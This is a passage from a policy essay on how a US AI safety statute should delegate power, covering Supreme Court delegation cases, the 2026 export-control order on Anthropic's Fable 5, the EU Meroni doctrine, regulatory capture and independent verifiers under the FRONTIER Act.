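AI has produced some of the same pressures. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, and officials used export controls on Fable 5 because they had no better power. These events resemble the crop contamination incidents more than a disaster, since they alarmed people without causing mass harm. Congress hasn't passed a federal AI safety mandate, so no court has struck one down. The closest parallel is with chemicals, because Illinois and California have passed laws on frontier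 developers, and companies that face several sets of state rules have a reason to want a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's draft offers them a three-year ban on state rules for model development in exchange for new federal duties.

But these pressures are pushing toward a first statute, and the same companies may feel much less urgency about repairing it. Utah's legislature did amend its AI law within a year, but the amendment narrowed companies' duties. Drafters could preserve some of the pressure by limiting federal preemption to the models that the AI Safety Office covers. States could then regulate any new kind of dangerous model that fell outside the office's mandate, and developers who disliked the state rules would have to ask Congress to bring the model under federal law.

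## How far courts let an agency stretch its mandate

An agency with an outdated statute can try applying it to a new problem without waiting for the legislature to act. If someone sues, a court decides whether the statute covers that problem. Since 2000 the US Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to claim large new powers this way, but it has also described the kind of statutory wording that judges will respect.

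### Cigarettes and car exhaust

In 1996 the FDA decided it could regulate cigarettes. Its 1938 statute defines drugs to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency reasoned that nicotine has that effect and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it, so it restricted sales and advertising to minors.

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FDA's existing statute did not let it regulate tobacco. The agency had denied for decades that it had this power, and since 1965 Congress had passed six tobacco laws on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority reasoned that if the statute did cover cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe. It also doubted that Congress would hand over a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a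 fashion". Congress gave the FDA explicit power over tobacco in 2009.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Clean Air Act gave the EPA power to regulate greenhouse gases. The Act tells the agency to limit any air pollutant from new cars that, in its administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because it thought it lacked the power, and a group of states sued. The majority accepted that the legislators who wrote the law might not have foreseen global warming, but concluded that they had used broad language to give the EPA "the flexibility necessary to forestall" the law's obsolescence. British judges reasoned in a similar way about cloned embryos in *Quintavalle*.

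Both statutes used general definitions, so wording alone doesn't explain the different results. Limiting car exhaust was already the EPA's job, and no other law suggested that Congress wanted to handle greenhouse gases itself. An AI Safety Office with a general power over "unsafe" systems could face the argument from the tobacco case if Congress later passed separate laws on subjects such as chatbots for children, because those laws would suggest that the office's mandate didn't cover those subjects.

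### The major questions doctrine

The Clean Air Act also lets the EPA limit emissions from existing power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean better equipment or practices at each plant. In 2015 it issued limits so strict that coal plants could meet them only by generating less power or paying for cleaner sources elsewhere.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) rejected that approach by six votes to three. Under the major questions doctrine, a judge should hesitate before accepting that an agency has a power of vast economic and political significance, especially one it has not claimed before. The agency must show "clear congressional authorization", and a plausible reading of the statute isn't enough.

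Justice Kagan objected in dissent that Congress writes broad grants so that agencies can respond to new and big problems. If she is right, the doctrine weakens broad mandates when their supporters need them most. The office could probably still rely on general words for a modest testing rule, but probably not for a licensing system that could keep a major product off the market. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to grant licensing power explicitly.

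*Delegation Doctrine* (Adler, 2024) describes the wider change, in which the Court seldom limits how much power Congress may delegate and instead asks whether Congress gave the agency the power at all.

### Judges stop deferring

*Loper Bright* (2024) arose from a 2020 rule in which the National Marine Fisheries Service required some fishing boats to pay for the federal observers they carried. The agency relied on a 1976 law that let it put observers on boats but didn't say that these boats had to pay. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges must now decide for themselves what those statutes mean.

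The Court left an important exception for statutes whose best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Such a statute may expressly let the agency define a term, tell it to fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then only fixes the boundaries of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

Suppose a statute covers "frontier models" without defining the term. Before 2024, the AI Safety Office could have chosen any reasonable definition, but now a judge would choose the best one. If the statute says that the office "shall define 'frontier model' by regulation", the office can again choose the definition.

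Courts have not settled which grants of power to an agency get lighter review. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) proposes that judges look at the clause that grants the power, since an ambiguous term in the statute no longer counts as a grant. A specific instruction to make rules on a subject would get lighter review, as would a hybrid of specific and general language, but a general power to make whatever rules the agency needs to carry out the law would not. The proposal gives drafters a good reason to attach a specific rulemaking clause to each decision they want the agency to make, though lower courts may draw the line elsewhere.

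### How much Congress may delegate

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its constitutional power to legislate to an agency. The Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). One of those rulings ended the National Recovery Administration's industry codes.

The latest attempt to revive the doctrine concerned telephone subsidies. A 1996 law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that supports service for rural areas, low-income people, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the contribution rate every quarter, and it reached 25.2 percent of the companies' relevant revenue in early 2022. The group Consumers' Research argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on what the agency could collect.

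In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the argument that Congress must set a numeric limit on the money an agency collects. Congress has to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, but it can do so in words. The law told the FCC to collect "sufficient" money. The majority read that as both a minimum and a maximum, because the law also says whom the subsidies serve and what kinds of service they cover. A number can be a weaker limit than words, since a high enough cap would leave an agency free to do almost anything.

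The law in this case describes the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC must revise as technology advances. The majority accepted this update clause because the conditions for adding a service stay fixed. The service must be essential, affordable and in wide use. By the same reasoning, an AI statute could let the office add dangerous capabilities to a list if the statute fixed the test that each addition must pass.

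The Court also allowed the FCC to rely on a nonprofit company to calculate the figures behind its rate, because the FCC can revise them and makes the final decision. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. The role of private auditors in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would be legally safer if the federal center wrote the standards and could overrule an audit.

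Under the same principle, courts also consider whether judges and the public can tell if an agency has obeyed the law, as Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, points out. A mandate to "make AI safe" would make that hard to tell. But the nondelegation doctrine remains a small risk for drafters. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a nondelegation challenge to the EPA's rules on refrigerant gases, as Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*.

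### Tariffs and the greenhouse-gas finding in 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the law doesn't authorize tariffs. They reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that no other statute's power to "regulate" includes a power to tax, and that no president had used this law for tariffs in almost fifty years.

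| Older words in the statute | New use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | Restrict cigarettes | Rejected 5–4, 2000 |
| Any "air pollutant" | Limit greenhouse gases from cars | Allowed 5–4, 2007 |
| "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or regular tests for 84 million workers | Blocked 6–3, 2022 |
| "Best system of emission reduction" | Shift power generation away from coal | Rejected 6–3, 2022 |
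| "Waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancel $430 billion of student debt | Rejected 6–3, 2023 |
| "Regulate … importation" | Impose tariffs of any size | Rejected 6–3, 2026 |

Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The law professor Ronald Levin therefore expects the doctrine to matter less than it once seemed to, partly because Justice Barrett now treats her version of it as ordinary interpretation too (*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

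The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs partly because tariffs concern foreign affairs. All three had voted against the EPA in *West Virginia*, so they could also vote against a domestic licensing rule for AI.

The tariff opinion also helps drafters because Chief Justice Roberts described how Congress grants a large power when it means to. Other trade laws use the word "duty". One caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days, and others require an investigation and public hearings. Congress could copy that form for AI. For example, it could let the office suspend a model's release for up to 150 days, but only after the office publishes test results that show a listed danger.

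Another weakness of broad wording is that the agency itself can later read it narrowly, as the EPA has done with greenhouse gases. After the 2007 ruling, the EPA found in 2009 that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, and it based its limits on vehicle emissions on that finding. It rescinded the finding in February 2026. It now argues that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, and that US vehicles emit too little to matter. Loyola University Chicago's *Environmental Groups Challenge EPA’s Rescission of Greenhouse Gas Regulations* adds that the EPA invokes the major questions doctrine to argue against its own power.

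*Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), by Harvard's environmental law program (EELP), finds tension between this position and *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It adds that Congress has never rejected the EPA's authority and has built on it in later laws. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that twenty-four states sued in March 2026 and that the litigation was still pending on November 19. If the courts agree that the Act gives the EPA no power to regulate greenhouse gases, Harvard EELP expects that future administrations couldn't regulate them under it either.

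The law's general wording therefore let the EPA take on a new problem in 2009 and let different officials abandon it in 2026. Congress could have prevented the second change by naming greenhouse gases in the part of the law that covers vehicles. An AI statute could likewise list the dangers that legislators already know about and let the agency add to that list but not remove anything from it.

### Two ways to write the same clause

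The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) offers a standard clause for delegations. Under the clause, an official "shall issue regulations establishing" a specific subject, and the text lists at least three things the regulations must include. The clause sets an 18-month deadline and ends the authority after ten years unless Congress renews it. The committee's report would also list every rule the committee understands the bill to authorize. The think tank notes that no congressional committee or drafting office has changed its practice since *Loper Bright*, although a committee could adopt the format on its own.

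Maine classifies each grant of rulemaking power as "routine technical" or "major substantive", and the legislature can review major substantive rules before they take effect. An AI statute could treat rules that adopt a new version of a safety test as routine technical, and rules that add a new category of dangerous capability as major substantive.

Twenty Republican senators want less delegation to agencies, and their working group's advice appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Legislative Drafter's Guide to Deference, Delegation, and Discretion after Loper Bright* (2025). The guide tells drafters to define every key term narrowly, put the cost-benefit analysis into the statute, leave agencies only "ministerial duties" (tasks that involve no judgment), and imagine how a creative administrator might misuse each phrase. Its list of words to avoid includes "reasonable", "appropriate"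 and "necessary". The Supreme Court also gives the first two as examples of words that give an agency flexibility.

A hypothetical clause for the AI Safety Office shows how the methods differ.

| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague original | The Office may take such measures as are necessary to ensure that advanced AI systems are safe. |
| Express delegation | The Office shall issue regulations establishing safety tests that developers must run before releasing a frontier model, including, at a minimum, tests of whether the model can help a user (1) make biological weapons, (2) make chemical weapons or (3) attack computer networks. The Office shall issue final rules within 18 months. This authority ends after ten years unless Congress renews it. |
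| Ministerial duties | Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer shall run the three tests in Schedule A and file the results. The Office shall publish each filing within ten days, and shall fine a developer $100,000 for each day that a filing is late. |

The next table gives the likely result of each clause in five situations.

| Situation | Vague original | Express delegation | Ministerial duties |
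|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sues to avoid testing | A judge decides what is "necessary" and "advanced" | The office should win | The developer should lose, since Congress imposed the duty itself |
| The office wants to license models | It probably loses | It loses, because the clause covers only tests | It loses |
| A danger appears that no test covers | The office can try to act, and may lose in court | The office can add a test | Only Congress can add a test |
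| A dangerous model needs only 4 × 10²⁵ operations | The office may be able to cover it | It depends on who defines "frontier model" | The law doesn't reach it |
| The director opposes the law | Nothing need happen | The office must issue rules, but they can be weak | The office must publish filings and impose fines |

Express delegation works best when the technology changes, but the think tank's format is flawed because "at a minimum" sets a minimum for the rules and no maximum. The only outer limit is the named subject, "safety tests", and developers and the office would fight over whether an inspection or a month of monitoring is a test. A drafter should also set a maximum, for example by capping how long the tests can delay a release. The statute also needs a separate grant of power to define "frontier model", or judges will define it.

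The ministerial version works well for tasks that won't change, such as publishing filings and fining late filers. Of the three versions, it also holds up best against a hostile director. Its weakness is Schedule A, because a test named in a statute can become obsolete while the law still requires it. A statute could make filing and fines ministerial duties and expressly delegate the content of the tests to the agency.

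### The export-control order on Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, is a recent example of an agency applying an old power to a new technology. The order also covered a second model, Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026), it barred every foreign national from accessing the models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

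The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. That letter cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to the citizens of every country.

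The main legal question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company releases nothing. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

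Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But a programmer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay therefore concludes that the legal basis is novel and uncertain. It says less about access from abroad, where Commerce's case may be stronger.

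Officials mostly defended the order on grounds of security and trust. The government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior official who blamed the order on the company's response to those concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

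Critics also objected to the secrecy. Commerce did not publish the letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it, and had not explained why it singled out one developer. Just Security adds that Commerce may be able to use only one-off private orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

A user of the models sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning on July 1. The order had lasted 18 days. Courts rarely decide a novel question that quickly, so officials can sometimes issue an order under a doubtful power and withdraw it before a judge rules.

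The power Commerce borrowed from export law was also poorly suited to the danger. It let Commerce distinguish between users only by nationality and location, but if people could bypass the safeguards, Americans could do so as easily as foreigners. An express power to suspend a model for a limited time, after a published finding and with a right of appeal, would have addressed the danger directly and let Anthropic contest the evidence.

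### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

In European law, the limits on delegation depend on who receives the power as well as how clearly the legislature granted it. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a levy on scrap metal that the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two private bodies in Brussels to run. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria. The Authority could not delegate wide discretion over economic policy, because the officials responsible under the treaty would no longer be making the choices.

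Lawyers later extended this "Meroni doctrine" to the EU's specialized agencies, and for decades it discouraged legislators from giving them real power. A 2014 ruling relaxed the doctrine. The case concerned short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. After the financial crisis, the EU had let its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to strike down this power, arguing that it involved too much discretion.

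The Court upheld the power because the law strictly limited it. The regulator could act only against cross-border threats to markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had not dealt with them adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and each ban expired after three months unless the regulator renewed it. These limits resemble those in the American tariff laws that Roberts described.

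The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, so the doctrine doesn't restrict it as it would a separate agency. If the EU moved this work to an independent agency, legislators could probably let it suspend a model for three months when tests found a listed capability and national authorities had failed to act. They probably couldn't let it decide how much risk Europeans should accept, even if the law said so explicitly. Congress, by contrast, can give an American agency much of that discretion if it says so and sets limits.

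In Europe, making an agency independent therefore adds a step to rulemaking. The securities regulator drafts many technical standards, but the Commission has to adopt them before they bind anyone. A separate AI agency would probably also need the Commission to act each time it wanted to replace an outdated safety test.

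## Accountability and capture under broad and narrow mandates

Courts can stop an agency that exceeds its statute, but an agency can stay within its statute and still favor the companies it regulates. Supporters of narrow mandates argue that discretion encourages this favoritism, because companies have more reason to lobby an official who has many choices to make. Supporters of broad mandates answer that an agency confined to one industry hears from almost no one outside it.

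### What would prove capture

People allege capture much more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They want anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest was, in terms that others could dispute, and to show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They also want evidence that the industry pushed for the change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

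Suppose the AI Safety Office drops its test of whether models help people make biological weapons. Developers save money, and a year later the director takes a job with one of them. To prove capture, a critic would still have to show that the test worked when the office dropped it and that developers' lobbying ended it. The office may have dropped the test because it no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. By the same standard, a much-quoted 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view is evidence only of what he expected.

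Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would gain from abolishing or replacing it. Older theories mostly described companies that used regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think recent allegations more often concern "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

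Proponents of a capture standard that requires evidence of motive accept that it will miss some real cases, since companies don't usually document their motives. A broad mandate makes the standard even harder to meet. Anyone can see when an agency skips an inspection that the statute requires every year, but if the statute only asks for "appropriate" oversight, a critic must first win an argument about what was appropriate.

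### Discretion and the number of industries

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes and fares, is the case that comes closest to meeting their standard for capture, though even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove. In 1975 Donald Baker, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that the board's discretion was at fault. He said agencies in general had received broad discretion and used it to favor the people they were supposed to regulate.

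A detailed statute doesn't prevent lobbying, because companies can lobby the legislators who write the details. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 paper made capture theory famous, took his main examples from state laws on truck weights and occupational licensing, where legislatures rather than agencies had made most of the rules.

The law professor Jonathan Macey (1992) looked at how many industries an agency's mandate covers. An agency with a single industry depends on it for information, political support and often its staff's next jobs. An agency with several industries hears from groups that disagree, so none easily dominates. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the single-industry problem "client politics". The Technology Liberation Front (2010), a technology policy blog, quotes a definition of the term in which one small interest gets most of a program's benefits while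 many people pay for it.

Suppose a weaker safety test saves each of six developers $10 million a year and costs each of 100 million households $1 a year in added risk. The public loses $100 million a year to save the developers $60 million, but no household will lobby over $1. Now suppose the office also regulates 200 hospitals and banks that build these models into their services, and that each would lose $200,000 a year if the models were less safe. Their trade associations would have $40 million a year at stake and a reason to oppose the change.

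This argument has some historical support. Bagley, a law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that simple capture theory became much harder to sustain after Congress passed health and safety laws that covered the whole economy, such as the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments. But Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas argued in 1987 that even these laws served as weapons against competitors, because their costs fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South. Carpenter and Moss reply that this correlation can't show that anyone designed the laws for that purpose.

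However, several industries can unite against an agency, as they did against the Federal Trade Commission in 1980. The groups that a broad mandate brings in may not care about safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose incomes AI threatens. Lawyers might ask the regulator to restrict legal advice from chatbots and call it a safety measure. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, adds that established companies can support safety rules because they raise rivals' costs.

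The Civil Aeronautics Board had wide discretion and regulated a single industry, so its record fits both explanations and doesn't favor either. In principle, an agency that covers many industries with limited discretion should resist capture best. But it would be wasteful to make the AI Safety Office regulate hospitals just so that hospitals would lobby it. Congress could instead give hospitals, insurers and safety groups a formal right to take part in the office's decisions about developers.

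### Control without detailed instructions

Legislators can keep some control over an agency even if its statute is vague. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two methods, police patrols and fire alarms. Under police patrols, Congress itself chooses to examine a sample of an agency's work, through audits and hearings. Under fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to learn what an agency is doing, complain to Congress and sue. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time and bring them problems that voters care about. They also thought alarms suited vague statutes, because a complaint gives Congress a concrete case in which to decide what it wants.

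In July 2026, Representative Obernolte followed the June draft with a narrower bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which gives outsiders several ways to raise concerns. Members of the public could confidentially report serious AI incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could sue developers for penalties. But the under secretary would have to review every report from a developer and could ignore reports from the public.

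Companies notice a needless rule much sooner than the public notices a missing one. If Congress supervised an AI office only by responding to complaints, it would therefore learn much more about the office's excesses than about its omissions. Routine reviews by Congress matter more here than in most fields, and they should sample the cases in which the office decided not to act.

McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast (1987) added that Congress can control an agency through its procedures. If an agency must announce a proposed rule, collect evidence and take comments, legislators learn of it while they can still object. Congress can also "stack the deck" by choosing who gets a hearing and who must prove what. A drug company must prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it. The 1976 chemicals law, by contrast, left the EPA to prove that a chemical already on sale was dangerous.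 An AI statute could put the burden of proof on developers or on the oversight agency, and that choice would decide most doubtful cases whatever the statute's stated purpose.

Stacking the deck, which means writing an agency's procedures to favor the coalition that passed its law, keeps the agency loyal to that coalition long after it has broken up. This helps if the coalition wanted safety and hurts if it included the industry. Congress would give up this influence if it exempted an AI regulator from ordinary rulemaking, as Mark and Scher recommend.

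Procedural requirements can also help people check an agency that knows more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that judges can check whether an agency gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence even if they can't tell whether it chose correctly. But agencies learn what judges look for. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love concluded that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will survive in court.

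These procedures mostly restrain an agency that wants to act. Gersen (2011) notes in *Designing Agencies* that agencies may also avoid controversial work, and that evidence is mixed on whether they seek ever more power. Preventing inaction requires deadlines and a right for outsiders to sue when the agency misses them.

Political attention can also change an agency while its mandate stays the same. In a model by Weingast (1978), producers dominate an agency once the wider public stops rewarding politicians for caring about its subject, and the agency revives when the public starts again. He found some support for this in Congress's budget decisions for several agencies but called the results tentative. More independence from politicians gives an agency stability and time to build expertise, but Carrigan and Poole (2015) warn that it can also make the agency less accountable and easier to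 capture.

### Agencies with two purposes

Congress has often told one agency both to promote an industry and to keep it safe. Three of these agencies lost that dual mandate after accidents or public disputes.

| Agency | Its two duties | What brought the change | Change | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Develop nuclear power and license reactors | Disputes over reactor safety in the early 1970s | Congress split it in 1974 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 |
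| Minerals Management Service | Lease the seabed, collect royalties and police drilling | Deepwater Horizon explosion and spill, 2010 | Interior Department divided it into three | Too few large spills to judge |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Promote aviation and keep it safe | ValuJet crash, 1996 | Congress removed the duty to promote | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 |

Some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own researchers publicly doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed. Congress later split the agency, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission still found traces of the old promotional outlook at the new regulator, which had inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff.

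The Minerals Management Service brought the government billions of dollars a year from offshore drilling, and the national commission on the 2010 spill concluded that this income had conflicted with safety from the start. Inspectors had also socialized with the managers they were supposed to check, and commentators quickly called the agency captured. Carpenter and Moss find capture plausible but unproven. Christopher Carrigan's chapter in their book suggests instead that the agency put production first because elected politicians wanted more domestic oil.

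The 1996 aviation reform changed less than it appears to have. The legislators who negotiated the law said they wanted to correct a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions. After the 737 MAX crashes, House investigators criticized the FAA for leaving much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees.

These cases can't show how much giving an agency two purposes raises the risk of an accident, because they are famous for their accidents and disputes, and agencies that combined two duties uneventfully attract no inquiries. They do show that removing a few words from a statute, or moving staff to a new building, may not change an agency's habits. An agency with two purposes can also neglect safety without being captured, since it may be doing what the legislature asked.

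AI bodies already have dual purposes. The EU's AI Act aims to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (quoted in Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026). In 2025 the US Commerce Department told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models for security risks, and also to secure American dominance in AI standards and resist burdensome foreign regulation.

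A duty to advance national leadership would strengthen an argument that developers already make. Experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said that developers regularly tell policymakers that regulation could cost the United States its race with China. At present, a director can set that argument aside. If the statute included this duty, the director would have to weigh the argument, and a developer could sue, claiming that the office hadn't done so.

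An office that ignored the benefits of AI might block useful models over small risks. Congress can assign the promotion of AI to another body and decide in the safety statute how much the benefits count. The FRONTIER Act tries to do the latter by treating a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer predicts $300 billion in benefits, and the model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. The developer knows most about the benefits and has an incentive to estimate them generously. A limit on risk that applied regardless of the benefits would prevent this result.

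### Influence on AI policy so far

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any state had passed a law on frontier developers. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine.

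Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence they had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, and one of those thought the idea made little sense when a training run costs billions of dollars. The sample was small and not random, and the experts were giving opinions about a debate in which there was almost no regulation to capture, so their answers are useful as a list of what to watch for.

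Newer studies do more counting but still don't measure capture. Birhane and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, but say they did not try to measure its extent. The most common categories were efforts to shape public debate and ways of evading existing law, and companies or officials often justified these actions by saying that regulation stifles innovation. News articles overrepresent what journalists find striking, and breaking a privacy law isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless it also changes regulation in the industry's favor.

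Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI, all of which had led to some government response. Adjusted for length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. That's reassuring about public comments, but the study doesn't cover private meetings, and a short comment from a company that an agency depends on may influence it more than a long one full of citations.

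The dependence on companies' knowledge worries me less as a matter of comments than of staff.

An agency that reads every comment may still have no one who can tell whether a company's technical claims are true. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, and that every remedy has a drawback. Staff on loan from companies bring knowledge but may expect to go back, and the value of an advisory council depends on who sits on it.

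One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another expert expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. *Law Proofing the Future* lists fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favor capture, and frontier AI has all three. But Reiss (2012) argues that companies can also help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that it is an empirical question when close contact serves the public.

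If the statute names the tests, Congress relies on developers' advice once, while drafting. Under a broad mandate, the oversight office chooses the tests and needs independent experts for as long as it exists. Without money for their salaries, the choice falls largely to the companies.

### Verifiers that developers pay

Private verifiers could supply some of the missing expertise, but the companies they assess would pay them. Under the Illinois law, Bullock notes, only the uncertain threat of lawsuits discourages developers from hiring verifiers that would approve them without real scrutiny.

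The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their precautions are adequate. It would also require a wider group of developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own published safety plans. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most such limits to conflict-of-interest and funding rules that the under secretary would have to write within 180 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the under secretary's rulemaking power "narrow", but how independent the IVOs are would depend heavily on how the under secretary used it.

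A ban on paying verifiers for a good result doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different verifier next time. If five developers each pay $20 million a year for verification, a verifier with two of them as clients loses half its income when one leaves.

The bill has several safeguards against this pressure:

- An IVO must send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't bury a bad one.
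- The under secretary can order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding.
- An IVO loses its licence if it stops being independent, if technical change makes its methods obsolete, or if models it verified prove inadequately protected and it had not warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes.

The bill would also bar lawsuits against an IVO over a catastrophe unless the plaintiff proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected even then. Few firms might enter the business without some protection, since no auditor could pay the damages from a pandemic. But a lenient IVO would then risk little except its licence, and the official who could revoke that licence would answer to a commerce secretary whose department also promotes American business.

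The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of routine checking a "police patrol", and it suits a problem that nobody outside would notice. The first report would be due within a year of the law's passage, probably before most assessments, because developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed. Later reports would be more useful if Congress required them to show how much of each IVO's income came from each developer and how many of its staff had left to work for one.

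An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Since the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is much easier than judging an AI developer's precautions. Random assignment would also be harder with only a few qualified verifiers. Congress would have to add any such system to the bill, because the current text has each developer hire its own verifier.

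## Which oversight bodies survive a change of government

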